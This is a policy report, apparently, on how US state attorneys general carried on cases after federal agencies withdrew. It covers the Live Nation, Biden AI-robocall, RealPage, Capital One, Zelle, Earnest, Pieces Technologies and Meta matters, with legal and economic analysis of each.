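Live Nation has asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argues that he let the jury see "highly prejudicial" evidence and gave mistaken instructions. Houghton's *Live Nations Demands Judge Overturn Monopoly Jury Verdict* (2026) reports that the company also argues that the states never proved economic harm to venues and that emotion swayed the jurors. Law360's *Live Nation Cites 2nd Circ. Eyewear Ruling In Fighting Verdict* reported that the two sides were still arguing in the autumn over how recent appeals court rulings affect these motions.

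The review of the settlement has grown more contentious. In July, 21 states asked to see communications among Live Nation, the DOJ and the White House, according to Interspace Music's *States Seek Discovery Into Live Nation-DOJ Antitrust Settlement*. Live Nation has acknowledged that its chief executive, Michael Rapino, spoke with President Trump in the weeks before the deal. In a filing quoted in TheWrap's *Live Nation Confirms CEO Michael Rapino Met With Trump Before Antitrust Settlement*, it said that the lawsuit's status came up but that "no substantive terms regarding any potential settlement were discussed". On October 22 the company disclosed further White House contacts, though none of this proves that politics decided the outcome.

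The legal standard favors approval. The DOJ argues that the judge must accept a decree that "falls within the range of acceptability", even if he would have ordered something stronger. But judges do not usually review a settlement after a jury has found the defendant liable on the claims being settled.

As of November 24, Subramanian had not ruled on the motions or the settlement, according to Houghton (2026), in *Live Nation Legal Tracker*. Houghton expected a decision on the motions before the end of the year. If the verdict survives, a remedies trial without a jury could begin in February 2027. Live Nation plans to appeal, and any order to sell Ticketmaster would probably be on hold into 2028.

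### Two earlier cases that ended badly

States had continued a case without the DOJ before, but achieved much less. In 1998 the DOJ and a group of states sued Microsoft, and in 2000 a trial judge ordered the company's breakup. A federal appeals court threw out that order the next year but upheld the central finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. The DOJ then agreed to a settlement that restricted Microsoft's conduct. Nine states accepted the settlement, but nine others and the District of Columbia refused.

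The holdout states asked for stronger measures, including a version of Windows from which computer makers could remove Microsoft's add-on programs. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly heard weeks of evidence in 2002, rejected most of their requests and imposed terms close to the DOJ's. Massachusetts alone pursued an appeal and lost in 2004. But in 2008 the states persuaded the same judge to extend much of the decree by about two years, a request the DOJ had not joined.

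The second case concerned T-Mobile's $26 billion purchase of Sprint. In July 2019 the DOJ agreed to allow the merger if the companies sold Sprint's prepaid business and other assets to DISH Network, which was supposed to become a new national competitor. Fourteen states, led by New York and California, sued to block the merger outright because they doubted that DISH could or would build a national network. Judge Victor Marrero ruled against them in February 2020, and the merger went ahead.

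Much of the difference lies in what the states had to prove. To block the T-Mobile merger, they had to persuade a judge that it would harm competition despite a federal remedy designed to prevent that harm. In Live Nation, they had to prove to a jury what the company had already done, and the jury did not have to decide whether the DOJ's terms were good enough. Money may also matter. Roger Alford, a former senior official in the DOJ's antitrust division, told Koenig that conduct cases can bring states millions or even billions of dollars in damages, while merger cases usually offer less.

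Microsoft is the more worrying precedent because the holdout states there also had a finding of liability, but failed when they asked a judge for more than the DOJ had accepted. The Live Nation states have not reached that stage yet. They have also lost part of the original case, and they will also face a judge who already has a federal settlement to consider.

The states have some advantages over those that held out in the Microsoft case. Ticketmaster was a separate company until 2010, so it is easier to split off than a piece of Microsoft, which had grown up as a single business. The appeals court in 2001 raised the difficulty of dividing such a company. The states can also point to two rounds of conduct rules that did not prevent the behavior the jury condemned. These are good arguments for a sale, but they don't guarantee one.

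### How much the states inherited

The states ran the trial alone for about a month, after preparing it jointly with the DOJ for 21 months. According to the case list on the Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Live Nation Entertainment, Inc. and Ticketmaster L.L.C* page, the plaintiffs defeated a motion to dismiss in March 2025. In February 2026 they survived Live Nation's attempt to win without a trial, and the judge ruled on its challenges to their experts. All of these rulings still applied after the DOJ left because the states had been parties throughout.

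The economic evidence was probably the most important thing the states kept. An antitrust plaintiff has to define a market and show that the defendant dominates it, which usually takes an economist with a lot of data. In a motion to exclude Nicholas Hill's testimony, Live Nation (2025) called him the plaintiffs' "chief economic expert". Hill was on the stand on March 23, two weeks after the DOJ settled, according to Inner City Press' *In Live Nation Trial Expert Hill Is Asked of Alternate Barclays Explanations*. It seems likely that he was the expert the states had scrambled to retain, and if so, they could hardly have continued the trial that month without him.

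The states had built some of the case themselves. The states seeking money had their own damages expert, Rosa Abrantes-Metz, whose testimony Live Nation is still trying to exclude. New York's lawyers knew the evidence well enough to question a major witness on a week's notice. The states alone decided to continue the trial and bore the risk of losing.

Still, the mistrial motion is strong evidence that the states depended on the DOJ. They had a tactical reason to exaggerate their difficulties, because they wanted more time. But they also told a judge, in public and in front of their opponent, that they might be unable to present their own case. If they had started without the DOJ, they probably would not have reached a verdict in April 2026, and perhaps not for years.

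Another case from the same spring suggests that states can sometimes begin a lawsuit on their own. The DOJ and the Federal Communications Commission closed their investigations of the broadcaster Nexstar's $6.2 billion purchase of Tegna without requiring any remedy. Eight states sued on March 18, and on April 17 a federal judge in California ordered Nexstar to run Tegna as an independent business until final judgment. The states got this order within a month and without a federal co-plaintiff, though the satellite company DirecTV helped by bringing a parallel challenge. The order is preliminary, so the states have not yet had to prove their full case.

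In AI cases, the stage at which a federal agency withdraws may therefore matter as much as whether it withdraws. If the FTC dropped its investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic at the subpoena stage, a state would have no court rulings to build on and no expert to rehire, and it might never see what the companies had given the FTC.

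## The AI robocall and RealPage: cases begun with federal partners

Unlike the Live Nation case, which involved alleged threats and contracts by the company's employees, two other joint cases involved software that caused much of the harm. One concerned robocalls to New Hampshire voters that used an AI clone of President Biden's voice, and the other concerned RealPage, whose program recommends rents to landlords. In both, state and federal enforcers together found out who was responsible and how the system worked, but they had much more trouble punishing anyone or getting money for the people affected.

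### Tracing the Biden robocall

On Sunday, January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, 9,581 calls went out to likely Democratic voters. A voice that sounded like President Biden's told them to "save your vote for the November election", implying that voting in the primary would prevent them from voting in November. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, reconstructs the scheme. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script, and a street magician he knew made the recording for $150 with voice software from Eleven Labs.

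Kramer also chose the number that appeared on voters' phones. It belonged to a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. Confused voters started calling that number the same evening, and the next morning the former chair complained to the New Hampshire attorney general's office.

Phone companies record which company handed them each call, so investigators could trace the robocalls despite the false number, which Kramer had told the magician made them untraceable. The Industry Traceback Group, a consortium that traces calls under federal law, found that Lingo Telecom had put some of the calls onto the network. Lingo named a customer, Life Corporation, which named a related company, Voice Broadcasting. Kramer was Voice Broadcasting's client. The FCC had subpoena answers covering the whole chain by February 7, about two weeks before the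 magician told his story to NBC News.

### What each enforcer did

Three enforcers sent demands on February 6, sixteen days after the calls:

- The FCC told Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls. It also told every other US phone company that it could refuse all of Lingo's traffic if Lingo did not act within 48 hours.
- The New Hampshire attorney general's office ordered Life to stop violating state election law.
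- The Anti-Robocall Multistate Litigation Task Force, a group of 51 attorneys general led by Indiana, North Carolina and Ohio, demanded that Life stop transmitting suspected illegal robocalls.

The FCC's threat was the most serious, because a phone company can do little business if other carriers refuse to connect with it. No state could have made that threat across the national network. New Hampshire contributed a local witness's complaint and a criminal code under which Kramer could go to prison. FCC and state investigators interviewed him together on February 29, and he admitted arranging the calls.

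On February 8 the FCC ruled that existing federal limits on calls using an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover AI-generated voices. That ruling clarified the law for later callers, but the FCC fined Kramer under a different statute, the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids sending misleading caller information with intent to defraud or cause harm. The FCC therefore had to show that Kramer had knowingly used someone else's number, and the violation did not depend on what the voice said or how he had made it.

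The FCC verified 3,000 of the calls, set a base penalty of $1,000 for each, and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. It imposed the $6 million fine in September 2024, after Kramer had failed to contest it. Lingo had settled the month before, agreeing to pay $1 million, half of what the FCC had proposed, and to check more carefully who its customers were and whether they had a right to the numbers they displayed.

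New Hampshire announced its criminal case in May 2024. The Washington Examiner's *Biden robocall scam mastermind fined $6 million for New Hampshire plot* reported 26 initial charges. Kramer went to trial on 22 of them: 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. Each felony carried a sentence of three and a half to seven years, according to Fortune (2024).

### An acquittal and a fine with no sign of payment

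On June 13, 2025, a jury acquitted Kramer on every count. He had told jurors he meant the calls as a warning about AI, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). His lawyers also argued that the primary was meaningless because the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned it, as WMUR's *Man found not guilty on all charges at trial over AI robocalls* (2025) reported.

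Jurors do not give reasons, so it is unclear which argument persuaded them. Better tracing would probably not have changed the result, because Kramer admitted what he had done. The two sides disputed his purpose and whether the election laws applied, and the state had to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. The FCC had to meet a lower standard of proof, and Kramer never filed a defense in its case.

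After the verdict, officials said that the FCC's fine still stood. When two enforcers rely on different laws, losing under one does not undo a win under the other. But the benefit is small if nobody collects the fine. Jessica Rosenworcel, the FCC's chairwoman at the time, had warned robocallers that "we will find you and you will pay", as NHPR (2024) reported. Kramer had 30 days to pay before the matter passed to the DOJ, according to Engadget's *FCC fines political consultant $6 million for deepfake robocalls*, and there is no public sign that he has paid.

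Private plaintiffs did get a court order against Kramer over misleading AI-generated political calls. The League of Women Voters, a voting-rights organization, sued him and three companies, Lingo, Life and Voice Broadcasting. The companies settled. According to the League, Life and Voice Broadcasting acknowledged in their settlement that the message "had the potential to intimidate voters".

All of these measures came after the vote. The companies that carried the calls were easier to hold to account than Kramer, who ordered them, because Lingo needed the FCC's goodwill to stay in business, while he could ignore the agency's letters.

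### How pooled data could raise rents

RealPage is the largest US provider of software that tells apartment landlords what to charge. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), a court filing that explains the federal settlement with the company, describes how the DOJ believes the software reduced competition:

1. Landlords' management programs send RealPage private data about their buildings, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. A competing landlord could not normally see any of it.
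2. RealPage trains models on the pooled data. One predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment, and two others predict how likely a current tenant is to renew.
3. For each type of apartment, the software combines these predictions with private data from competing buildings and recommends a rent.
4. Rules called guardrails then adjust the recommendation. The software would not recommend a rent below a floor calculated from competitors' data, but it could go above the matching ceiling.
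5. The landlord accepts the recommendation, in some cases through a feature that does so automatically.

Suppose a landlord has twenty empty apartments listed at $2,000 a month. Without the software, she might cut the rent to $1,800 to fill them, and the building across the street might have to follow. But the software might have a floor of $1,900 and recommend nothing lower. The building across the street uses the same software and never has to match $1,800. Both landlords collect more rent per apartment without having spoken to each other.

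The legal difficulty in the RealPage case was showing that the landlords had made an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain competition, and a landlord who simply watches a rival's advertised rents has not made one. The DOJ and the states argued that the landlords' contracts with RealPage were agreements of this kind, because each landlord agreed to supply its private data and to use the software as designed, knowing that its competitors did the same. The complaint also alleged that rival landlords discussed pricing at RealPage's user meetings, which is a more traditional kind of evidence.

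### The DOJ settles with RealPage

A 2022 investigation by the news organization ProPublica brought the practice to public attention, according to CRE Daily's *RealPage Landlords Settle Rent-Fixing Claims for $218M*. Renters filed class actions in late 2022 and early 2023, and the District of Columbia became the first government to sue in November 2023. The DOJ and a group of states filed their joint case in North Carolina on August 23, 2024, and added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025. Nine states are now plaintiffs: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois, Massachusetts, Minnesota, North Carolina, Oregon and Tennessee.

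On November 24, 2025, the DOJ settled with RealPage. The company paid no fine or damages, but it accepted detailed limits on its software:

- When it recommends a rent, the software may not use private data from competing buildings, with narrow exceptions.
- RealPage may train models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from a lease still in effect. Its current models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state.
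- If rents can rise above the ceiling by some percentage, they must be able to fall below the floor by the same percentage, and each landlord sets that figure for itself.
- A monitor checks compliance for three years, and the DOJ can inspect the software's code and documents on how RealPage trains it.

The settlement lasts seven years, though the DOJ may end it after four. RealPage had to start complying before the court approved the settlement in May 2026, according to Dixon (2026) in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*.

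The ban on using rivals' current data removes the most direct way for the software to align rents, and the limit on geography makes it hard for a model to learn what a particular city's renters will pay. Basel Musharbash, an antimonopoly lawyer, therefore went too far when he said the deal "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy", as Common Dreams reported. But landlords may still use one model trained on data from all of them, and their rents could still move together to some extent. Much of the settlement's value depends on whether the monitor and the DOJ use their access to the code.

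### What the states added

The states did not sign the federal settlement and, as in the Live Nation case, kept suing after the DOJ settled with the main defendant. North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, said of RealPage, "I'll just take them to trial, and we'll let a jury decide", according to the Private Equity Stakeholder Project, a nonprofit.

RealPage argued that its deal with the DOJ made the states' antitrust claims moot, leaving the court nothing to decide. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reported the states' opposition in September 2026. About two weeks later, the court refused to throw out their case, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026). The ruling lets the suit continue but does not decide whether RealPage broke the law.

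The nine states have had more success with landlords, usually by following a DOJ settlement with a demand for money. Greystar, the country's largest landlord, settled with the DOJ in August 2025 without paying anything, then agreed in November to pay the states $7 million. The states' terms were otherwise much the same as the DOJ's, according to Singer, Chun and colleagues (2025). LivCor, a landlord owned by the investment firm Blackstone, settled with the DOJ in December 2025 and in June 2026 agreed to pay the states $7 million. It must also stop using software that relies on competitors' private data and help the states with their case against RealPage, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces $7 Million Settlement with Property Management Company LivCor* (2026).

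State law made these payments possible. The DOJ cannot collect civil penalties in an ordinary Sherman Act suit. The Colorado Attorney General's *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026) shows that the states asked for an injunction under federal law and penalties under their own statutes, including North Carolina's UDAP law.

Other attorneys general have sued separately. New Jersey is suing RealPage and ten landlords, and Kentucky has settled with Greystar and a second landlord. The District of Columbia has collected the most money of any single jurisdiction whose figures are public. Its attorney general's office says RealPage's software has priced about 60% of apartments in the city's larger buildings, according to Multifamily Dive.

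| Plaintiff | Defendant | Date | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOJ | Greystar | August 2025 | None |
| DOJ | RealPage | November 2025 | None |
| Nine states | Greystar | November 2025 | $7 million |
| Nine states | LivCor | June 2026 | $7 million |
| District of Columbia | W.C. Smith | June 2025 | Over $1 million |
| District of Columbia | Avenue5 and Bell Partners | June 2026 | $1.4 million |
| District of Columbia | Two more landlords | September 2026 | $9.3 million |
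| Renters (private class action) | Group of settling defendants | Approved October 2026 | $359.9 million |

The District's three rounds of settlements total about $11.7 million, almost as much as the combined amount obtained by nine states with many times its population. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison announces $7 million settlement with nation's largest landlord* (2025) puts Greystar's portfolio at nearly 950,000 rental units. Greystar's $7 million payment therefore comes to less than $8 per unit, although only nine states shared it. Minnesota's share was about $483,000.

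### Where both levels fell short

The DOJ was well placed to change the product because RealPage sells the same software across the country, so one federal settlement changed it everywhere. The DOJ's antitrust division also employs economists who can work out how a pricing model affects a market. The states could impose penalties and had a reason to continue after the DOJ stopped. They also had some influence over the DOJ's own case, because RealPage must make at least 25 employees available for interviews about the remaining landlords only if it first settles with certain states.

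Neither the federal government nor the states recovered much money for renters. The LivCor payment consists of penalties and fees for the states. Private lawyers won settlements worth about 25 times as much as the nine states received, for people who had rented in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court in Tennessee has approved those settlements.

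The private deals also restricted some attorneys general. In July 2026 the Tennessee court ruled that the District of Columbia, Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington could still seek fines and injunctions, but that the deals limited their claims for damages on renters' behalf (Koenig, 2026, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*). In August the five tried again to intervene to protect their enforcement rights. The judge refused but agreed to consider their objections, according to Law360's *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks*.

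The federal and state cases also moved slowly. About three years passed between ProPublica's investigation and the first enforceable federal limit on RealPage's software. The District of Columbia's 2023 case was set for trial on March 29, 2027, but a judge canceled that date in November 2026, as Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reported.

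## Consumer finance: states take up cases the federal bureau dropped

New York has twice sued over conduct that the CFPB had challenged in lawsuits it later dropped. These cases are the most direct test of a backstop because New York took over enforcement on largely the same facts and for largely the same injured customers. One suit helped improve a nationwide settlement that had not paid anyone by the summer of 2026, and the other has only recently survived a motion to dismiss. Massachusetts and Texas have meanwhile used ordinary consumer law against AI products themselves.

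### The bureau stops work

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the CFPB published *Strengthening State-Level Consumer Protections*, which urged states to ban abusive practices as well as unfair and deceptive ones, give their attorneys general stronger investigative powers, and make it easier for consumers to sue. Gillis and colleagues note that few state statutes mention abusive practices. Under federal law, these include taking unreasonable advantage of a customer's failure to understand a product's costs or risks. New York's FAIR Act added a ban on abusive practices to the state's law a year later.

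President Trump then fired the bureau's director. His administration halted nearly all of the bureau's work, closed its headquarters and moved to fire many of its staff, according to *NY attorney general sues Zelle's parent company*, an Associated Press story carried by AM 920 The Answer. The trade publication Banking Dive reported that by mid-May 2025 the bureau had dropped 18 lawsuits under its acting director, Russell Vought, and had said it would shift enforcement and supervision to the states.

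The bureau dismissed its Capital One and Zelle cases with prejudice, so it cannot bring the same claims again, even under a new director. New York was not a party to either case and remained free to sue.

### What the Dodd-Frank Act lets states do

Section 1042 of the Dodd-Frank Act allows a state attorney general to enforce the federal ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices in consumer finance. This power is most useful in states whose own laws against unfair and deceptive practices exempt lenders, because a state exemption does not limit a federal claim. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau cannot veto a state's case. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew its broad 2022 interpretation of these state powers, but the statute did not change.

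The act's exception for national banks covers many of the country's largest lenders. A state can sue a national bank under state consumer law if federal banking law does not preempt the claim. But in *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an attorney general cannot use the office's own subpoenas to inspect a national bank's records before suing, because federal law reserves that kind of inspection for federal regulators. States therefore cannot begin an investigation in the usual way, and they depend more on evidence that a federal agency or private plaintiffs have already gathered.

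### Capital One's two savings accounts

Capital One advertised its 360 Savings account as "high interest," with one of the best rates in the country. In September 2019 it launched 360 Performance Savings, which was identical in every important way except that it paid more. The bank then held the old account's rate at 0.30% while national rates rose. By January 2024 the new account paid 4.35%, so a customer with $10,000 in the old one was earning about $30 a year instead of about $435.

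The CFPB's *Complaint & Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), filed on January 14, alleged that the bank had hidden the difference. According to the complaint, the bank replaced the old account's web pages with nearly identical ones for the new account, left existing savers out of its marketing campaign, and told branch staff not to bring up switching. By July 2024, fewer than a quarter of the people who held the old account when the new one launched had opened the new one. The bureau brought one claim of abuse, two of deception and one under the federal rules on advertising deposit accounts, and put the unpaid interest at more than $2 billion. Capital One denies wrongdoing and told Banking Dive that it had advertised the new account widely, including on national television.

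The bureau dropped the case on February 27, 2025, and New York sued the same two companies eleven weeks later. The state relied on both state and federal consumer law, according to State AG Report's *NY Brings Down Hammer on CapitalOne Over “High Interest” Savings Accounts*. It could build on earlier cases. Its complaint quoted an instruction that employees "only be reactive" about the new account, which the CFPB had already published. Private plaintiffs had been suing since July 2023, and their combined class action was due for trial in July 2025.

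In June 2025, Capital One and the private plaintiffs agreed to settle for $300 million in cash and $125 million in extra future interest. The settlement would have let the bank keep paying holders of the old account a lower rate. New York's attorney general and 17 others objected. They calculated that in the time the bank would take to pay the $125 million, it would have owed $800 million at the higher rate, according to ConsumerAffairs' *AGs fight proposed Capital One settlement over unpaid interest*. Capital One argued that the settlement should block New York's own suit.

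On November 6, Judge David Novak refused to approve the deal. He said he would be inclined to accept one with $425 million in cash and a plan to move savers into the better account unless they declined. In December, the parties reached a new settlement that provides the $425 million and matches the two accounts' rates. The *Stipulation and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2026) lets New York and seven other states enforce those terms, and forbids Capital One from violating those states' laws by deceiving customers about savings rates. It includes no civil penalty, although New York had asked for one.

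The states can reasonably claim credit for some of the improvement over the first deal, but not for the whole recovery. The cash rose by $125 million. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Helps Secure $425 Million Capital One Settlement* (2026) estimates that the matched rates will provide $530 million in future interest, compared with $125 million under the first deal. By those figures, the package grew from $425 million to about $955 million. Some class members had also objected, and Novak set the new terms, but the matched rates addressed the states' main complaint.

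The settlement is still a compromise. A court-appointed expert estimated the savers' past losses at between $742 million and $1.098 billion, so the cash covers 38% to 57% of them, according to the Capital One 360 Savings Account Litigation settlement website's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The cash covers about a fifth of the CFPB's figure of $2 billion.

Novak gave final approval on April 20, 2026, but a customer appealed in June, arguing that the deal was far too small. Grieve's *Why Capital One Settlement Payments Are Delayed* reports that more than five million people may have to wait a year or longer for their money. The appeal also delays the higher interest rate and the ban on deceptive statements, because both begin only when the settlement takes effect. New York does not have to dismiss its own suit until then, so it can still pursue the suit if the appeal succeeds.

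### Fraud on the Zelle network

Zelle lets customers of different banks send each other money within minutes. Early Warning Services, owned by a group of large banks, runs it. In December 2024 the CFPB sued the company along with Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo, alleging that they had failed to protect users from fraud. The bureau estimated that the three banks' customers had lost more than $870 million. It dropped the case in March 2025.

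New York sued in August, five months later, but named only Early Warning Services as a defendant. The state alleges that the company rushed Zelle to market in 2017 without critical safety features and let more than $1 billion in scam payments go through. It calls the company's advertising deceptive, including the claim that users "can send money safely", according to Kelley Drye's *NY AG Zeroes in on Zelle with Lawsuit*. The company allegedly ignored basic safeguards until 2023, when new measures sharply reduced losses. If New York can prove that, it will have good evidence that earlier safeguards would have worked. The state wants refunds for New Yorkers and an order keeping the protections in place, according to America's Credit Unions' *New York AG sues Zelle operator over alleged fraud protection failures*.

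On July 20, 2026, Justice Phaedra Perry-Bond let most of the case proceed. Early Warning Services had argued that it only runs a network and is not responsible for what criminals do on it. The judge held that the state had adequately alleged misconduct by the company itself in how it designed, operated, monitored and marketed Zelle, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *New York Court Refuses to Dismiss Attorney General's Sweeping Fraud Case* (2026). She had to assume that the state's allegations were true, so New York still has to prove them.

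The ruling matters for AI because developers are likely to raise the same defense when customers misuse a model. The FTC was unwilling to hold Rytr responsible for fake reviews that its users might post. New York's theory is stronger on two points: the state alleges that Early Warning Services knew about the fraud and had told the public its service was safe.

| | Capital One: CFPB | Capital One: New York | Zelle: CFPB | Zelle: New York |
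|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | January 2025 | May 2025 | December 2024 | August 2025 |
| Defendants | The bank and its parent | The same | Early Warning Services and three banks | Early Warning Services |
| Law | Federal | State and federal | Federal | State |
| Customers | Millions nationwide | Nationwide, through the class settlement | Nationwide | New Yorkers |
| Money | Over $2 billion in unpaid interest alleged | Restitution, damages, penalties and profits sought | Over $870 million in losses alleged | Restitution sought; over $1 billion in scam payments alleged |
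| Gap after the CFPB left | – | 2.5 months | – | 5 months |
| Latest result | Dropped February 2025 | $425 million settlement approved, under appeal | Dropped March 2025 | Most of the case survived in July 2026 |

New York refiled quickly in both cases. The gap before each state suit was short compared with the time each case has taken since.

### Earnest and the automated credit decision

In July 2025, Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender that used an algorithm to help decide who could borrow and on what terms. Attorney General Andrea Campbell alleged that the company had never properly tested its models for discrimination. One model used the cohort default rate of the applicant's college, which is the share of its former students who default on their loans. The state alleged that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Until 2023, Earnest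 also automatically rejected applicants who were neither citizens nor green card holders.

The legal theory was disparate impact, under which a neutral rule can be unlawful if it harms a protected group without sufficient justification. Gillis and colleagues describe the usual three-step test. The plaintiff first shows that a practice produced unequal outcomes, and the lender offers a business reason for the practice. The plaintiff then tries to show that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose.

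Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from White borrowers and 1,000 from Black borrowers, and its model approves 600 and 420 of them. The disparate-impact ratio compares the two approval rates:

(420 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (600 ÷ 1,000) = 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70.

Employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. Lending law has no fixed cutoff, and an investigator can't tell from a low ratio which part of the model is responsible. To find out, the investigator can rerun the same applications without the college default rate. If the model now approves 590 White and 500 Black applicants, the ratio rises to about 0.85. If expected loan losses barely change, the lender has little reason to keep using the college default rate, and the state has found a less discriminatory alternative.

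In an unfairness claim, the state would instead ask whether the 80 Black applicants who lost a loan because of the college rate had suffered a substantial injury, whether they could have avoided it, and whether the rate's benefits outweighed the harm. They could hardly have avoided it, because they had chosen their colleges years before. Gillis and colleagues therefore argue that unfairness should be a separate test from disparate impact.

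Both approaches require the lender's records, because a rejected applicant sees only one decision and cannot calculate a ratio from it. Lenders outside the mortgage market generally may not ask about race, so investigators often have to estimate it from applicants' names and addresses. Massachusetts could demand Earnest's records because the company is not a national bank.

The settlement requires Earnest to stop using the college default rate and the immigration rule, to keep an inventory of its models and test them for unfair outcomes, and to report to the attorney general's office. These duties govern how Earnest runs its automated systems, which a refund alone would not do. The settlement came three months after a presidential executive order condemned disparate-impact liability, so Massachusetts was enforcing a legal theory that the federal government was abandoning.

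### Pieces Technologies and an accuracy claim

Texas settled with Pieces Technologies in September 2024, before the federal retreat. The Dallas company sold hospitals software that used generative AI to summarize patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which would mean its summaries almost never contained a seriously false statement. Attorney General Ken Paxton alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled at least four major Texas hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty.

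Such a low error rate is hard to prove. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000, a company would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. It would also need to define "severe" and use reviewers who could recognize a clinical mistake. A precise safety claim is easier to challenge than a vague one because an attorney general can ask for the test that produced the number without having to design another.

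For five years, Pieces must either explain how it defines and calculates any accuracy figures it advertises or have an independent auditor support them. It must also warn customers about harmful uses it knows or reasonably should know about. The settlement does not set a minimum accuracy for the software.

### What the states could not replace

New York and its allies obtained nationwide refunds from Capital One by improving a private class action settlement. New Yorkers will receive about $34 million of the $425 million, according to *Capital One settlement returns millions* (2026), or 8%. Without the class action, each state might have had to seek money only for its own residents, as New York is now doing in the Zelle case.

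Private lawsuits are also becoming harder to bring. On November 18, 2026, Capital One began telling checking and savings customers that they must take disputes to private arbitration and may not join class actions, unless they opt out in writing within 30 days (Rouzer, 2026, *Capital One Forces Bank Customer Disputes Out of Court and Into Private Arbitration*). An arbitration clause does not bind an attorney general, who never agreed to it. Public enforcement will therefore matter more in the next dispute of this kind, and savers in states that do not sue may have nobody to recover their money.

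States would find it harder to replace the CFPB's bank examinations than its lawsuits. The CFPB can examine banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and its examiners can inspect records and test lending models without first suspecting a violation. States can examine the lenders they license, but not national banks. If a national bank used a credit model like the one in the example above, a state might have to wait for complaints from applicants who could not know that the model was the problem.

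Examinations also produce confidential reports on a bank's weaknesses and its promises to fix them. The CFPB can share these reports with state agencies, but an attorney general generally cannot compel it to. If the bureau stops examining a bank, it will have no new reports to share, even if it is willing.

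## Meta: nearly every state sues over harm to young users

State attorneys general investigated Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, sued it and took it to trial without any federal agency joining the case. On August 26, 2026, they won a settlement worth up to about $18 billion, which also limits how long teenagers can spend on Meta's apps. It took almost five years and is the largest recent result that states have achieved without a federal partner.

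### From a leak to a trial

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal Meta research on how Instagram affected teenagers, which a former employee, Frances Haugen, had leaked. Two months later, a bipartisan group of attorneys general, with Florida among its leaders, announced an investigation into Meta's promotion of Instagram to young people.

The main lawsuit followed on October 24, 2023, in federal court in California. According to the *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), which the two sides filed to end the case, the 29 plaintiff states alleged that Meta had violated their UDAP laws by misleading the public about the dangers of its platforms. They also alleged that it had violated the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) by collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. COPPA is a federal law, but Congress lets states enforce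 it, so this claim did not need a federal plaintiff. Nine other attorneys general sued in their own states, according to PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*.

In June 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to let Meta end the case without a trial. She found factual disputes over deception, harmful design and what Meta knew about users under 13, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). She also ruled that, if COPPA applied, Meta had not met its rules on parental notice and consent.

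The trial opened in Oakland on August 18. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went first, in a test case for the other states. They sought roughly $200 billion in penalties, according to *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Two whistleblowers and a psychology expert testified, the Daily Journal reported. The states argued that Meta's own studies showed young users had harmful experiences far more often than the company admitted, according to Michigan Public (2026).

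On the second Tuesday, the states' lawyers called Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, to testify. They accused him of publicly promoting "Take a Break", a feature that reminds users to close the app, even though very few teenagers used it. The two sides settled before he was due back on the stand the next morning.

| Step | Date | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper publishes leaked research | September 2021 | – |
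| Attorneys general announce investigation | November 2021 | 2 months |
| States sue | October 2023 | 23 months |
| Trial opens | August 18, 2026 | 34 months |
| Parties settle and judge approves | August 26, 2026 | 8 days |
| Product changes due | Late February 2027 | 6 months |

The trial lasted eight days, but according to the joint motion, the parties had been negotiating for more than two years. The trial therefore didn't start the talks, though it probably helped to finish them.

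### New Mexico wins first

New Mexico sued Meta separately in state court in December 2023, focusing on the sexual exploitation of children. Investigators for Attorney General Raúl Torrez created accounts posing as children and recorded the sexual material and messages the accounts received. This let the state gather some of its best evidence without a subpoena.

In March 2026, 27 months after the state sued, a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law and set civil penalties of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal. The state's public nuisance claim went to a judge in a second phase.

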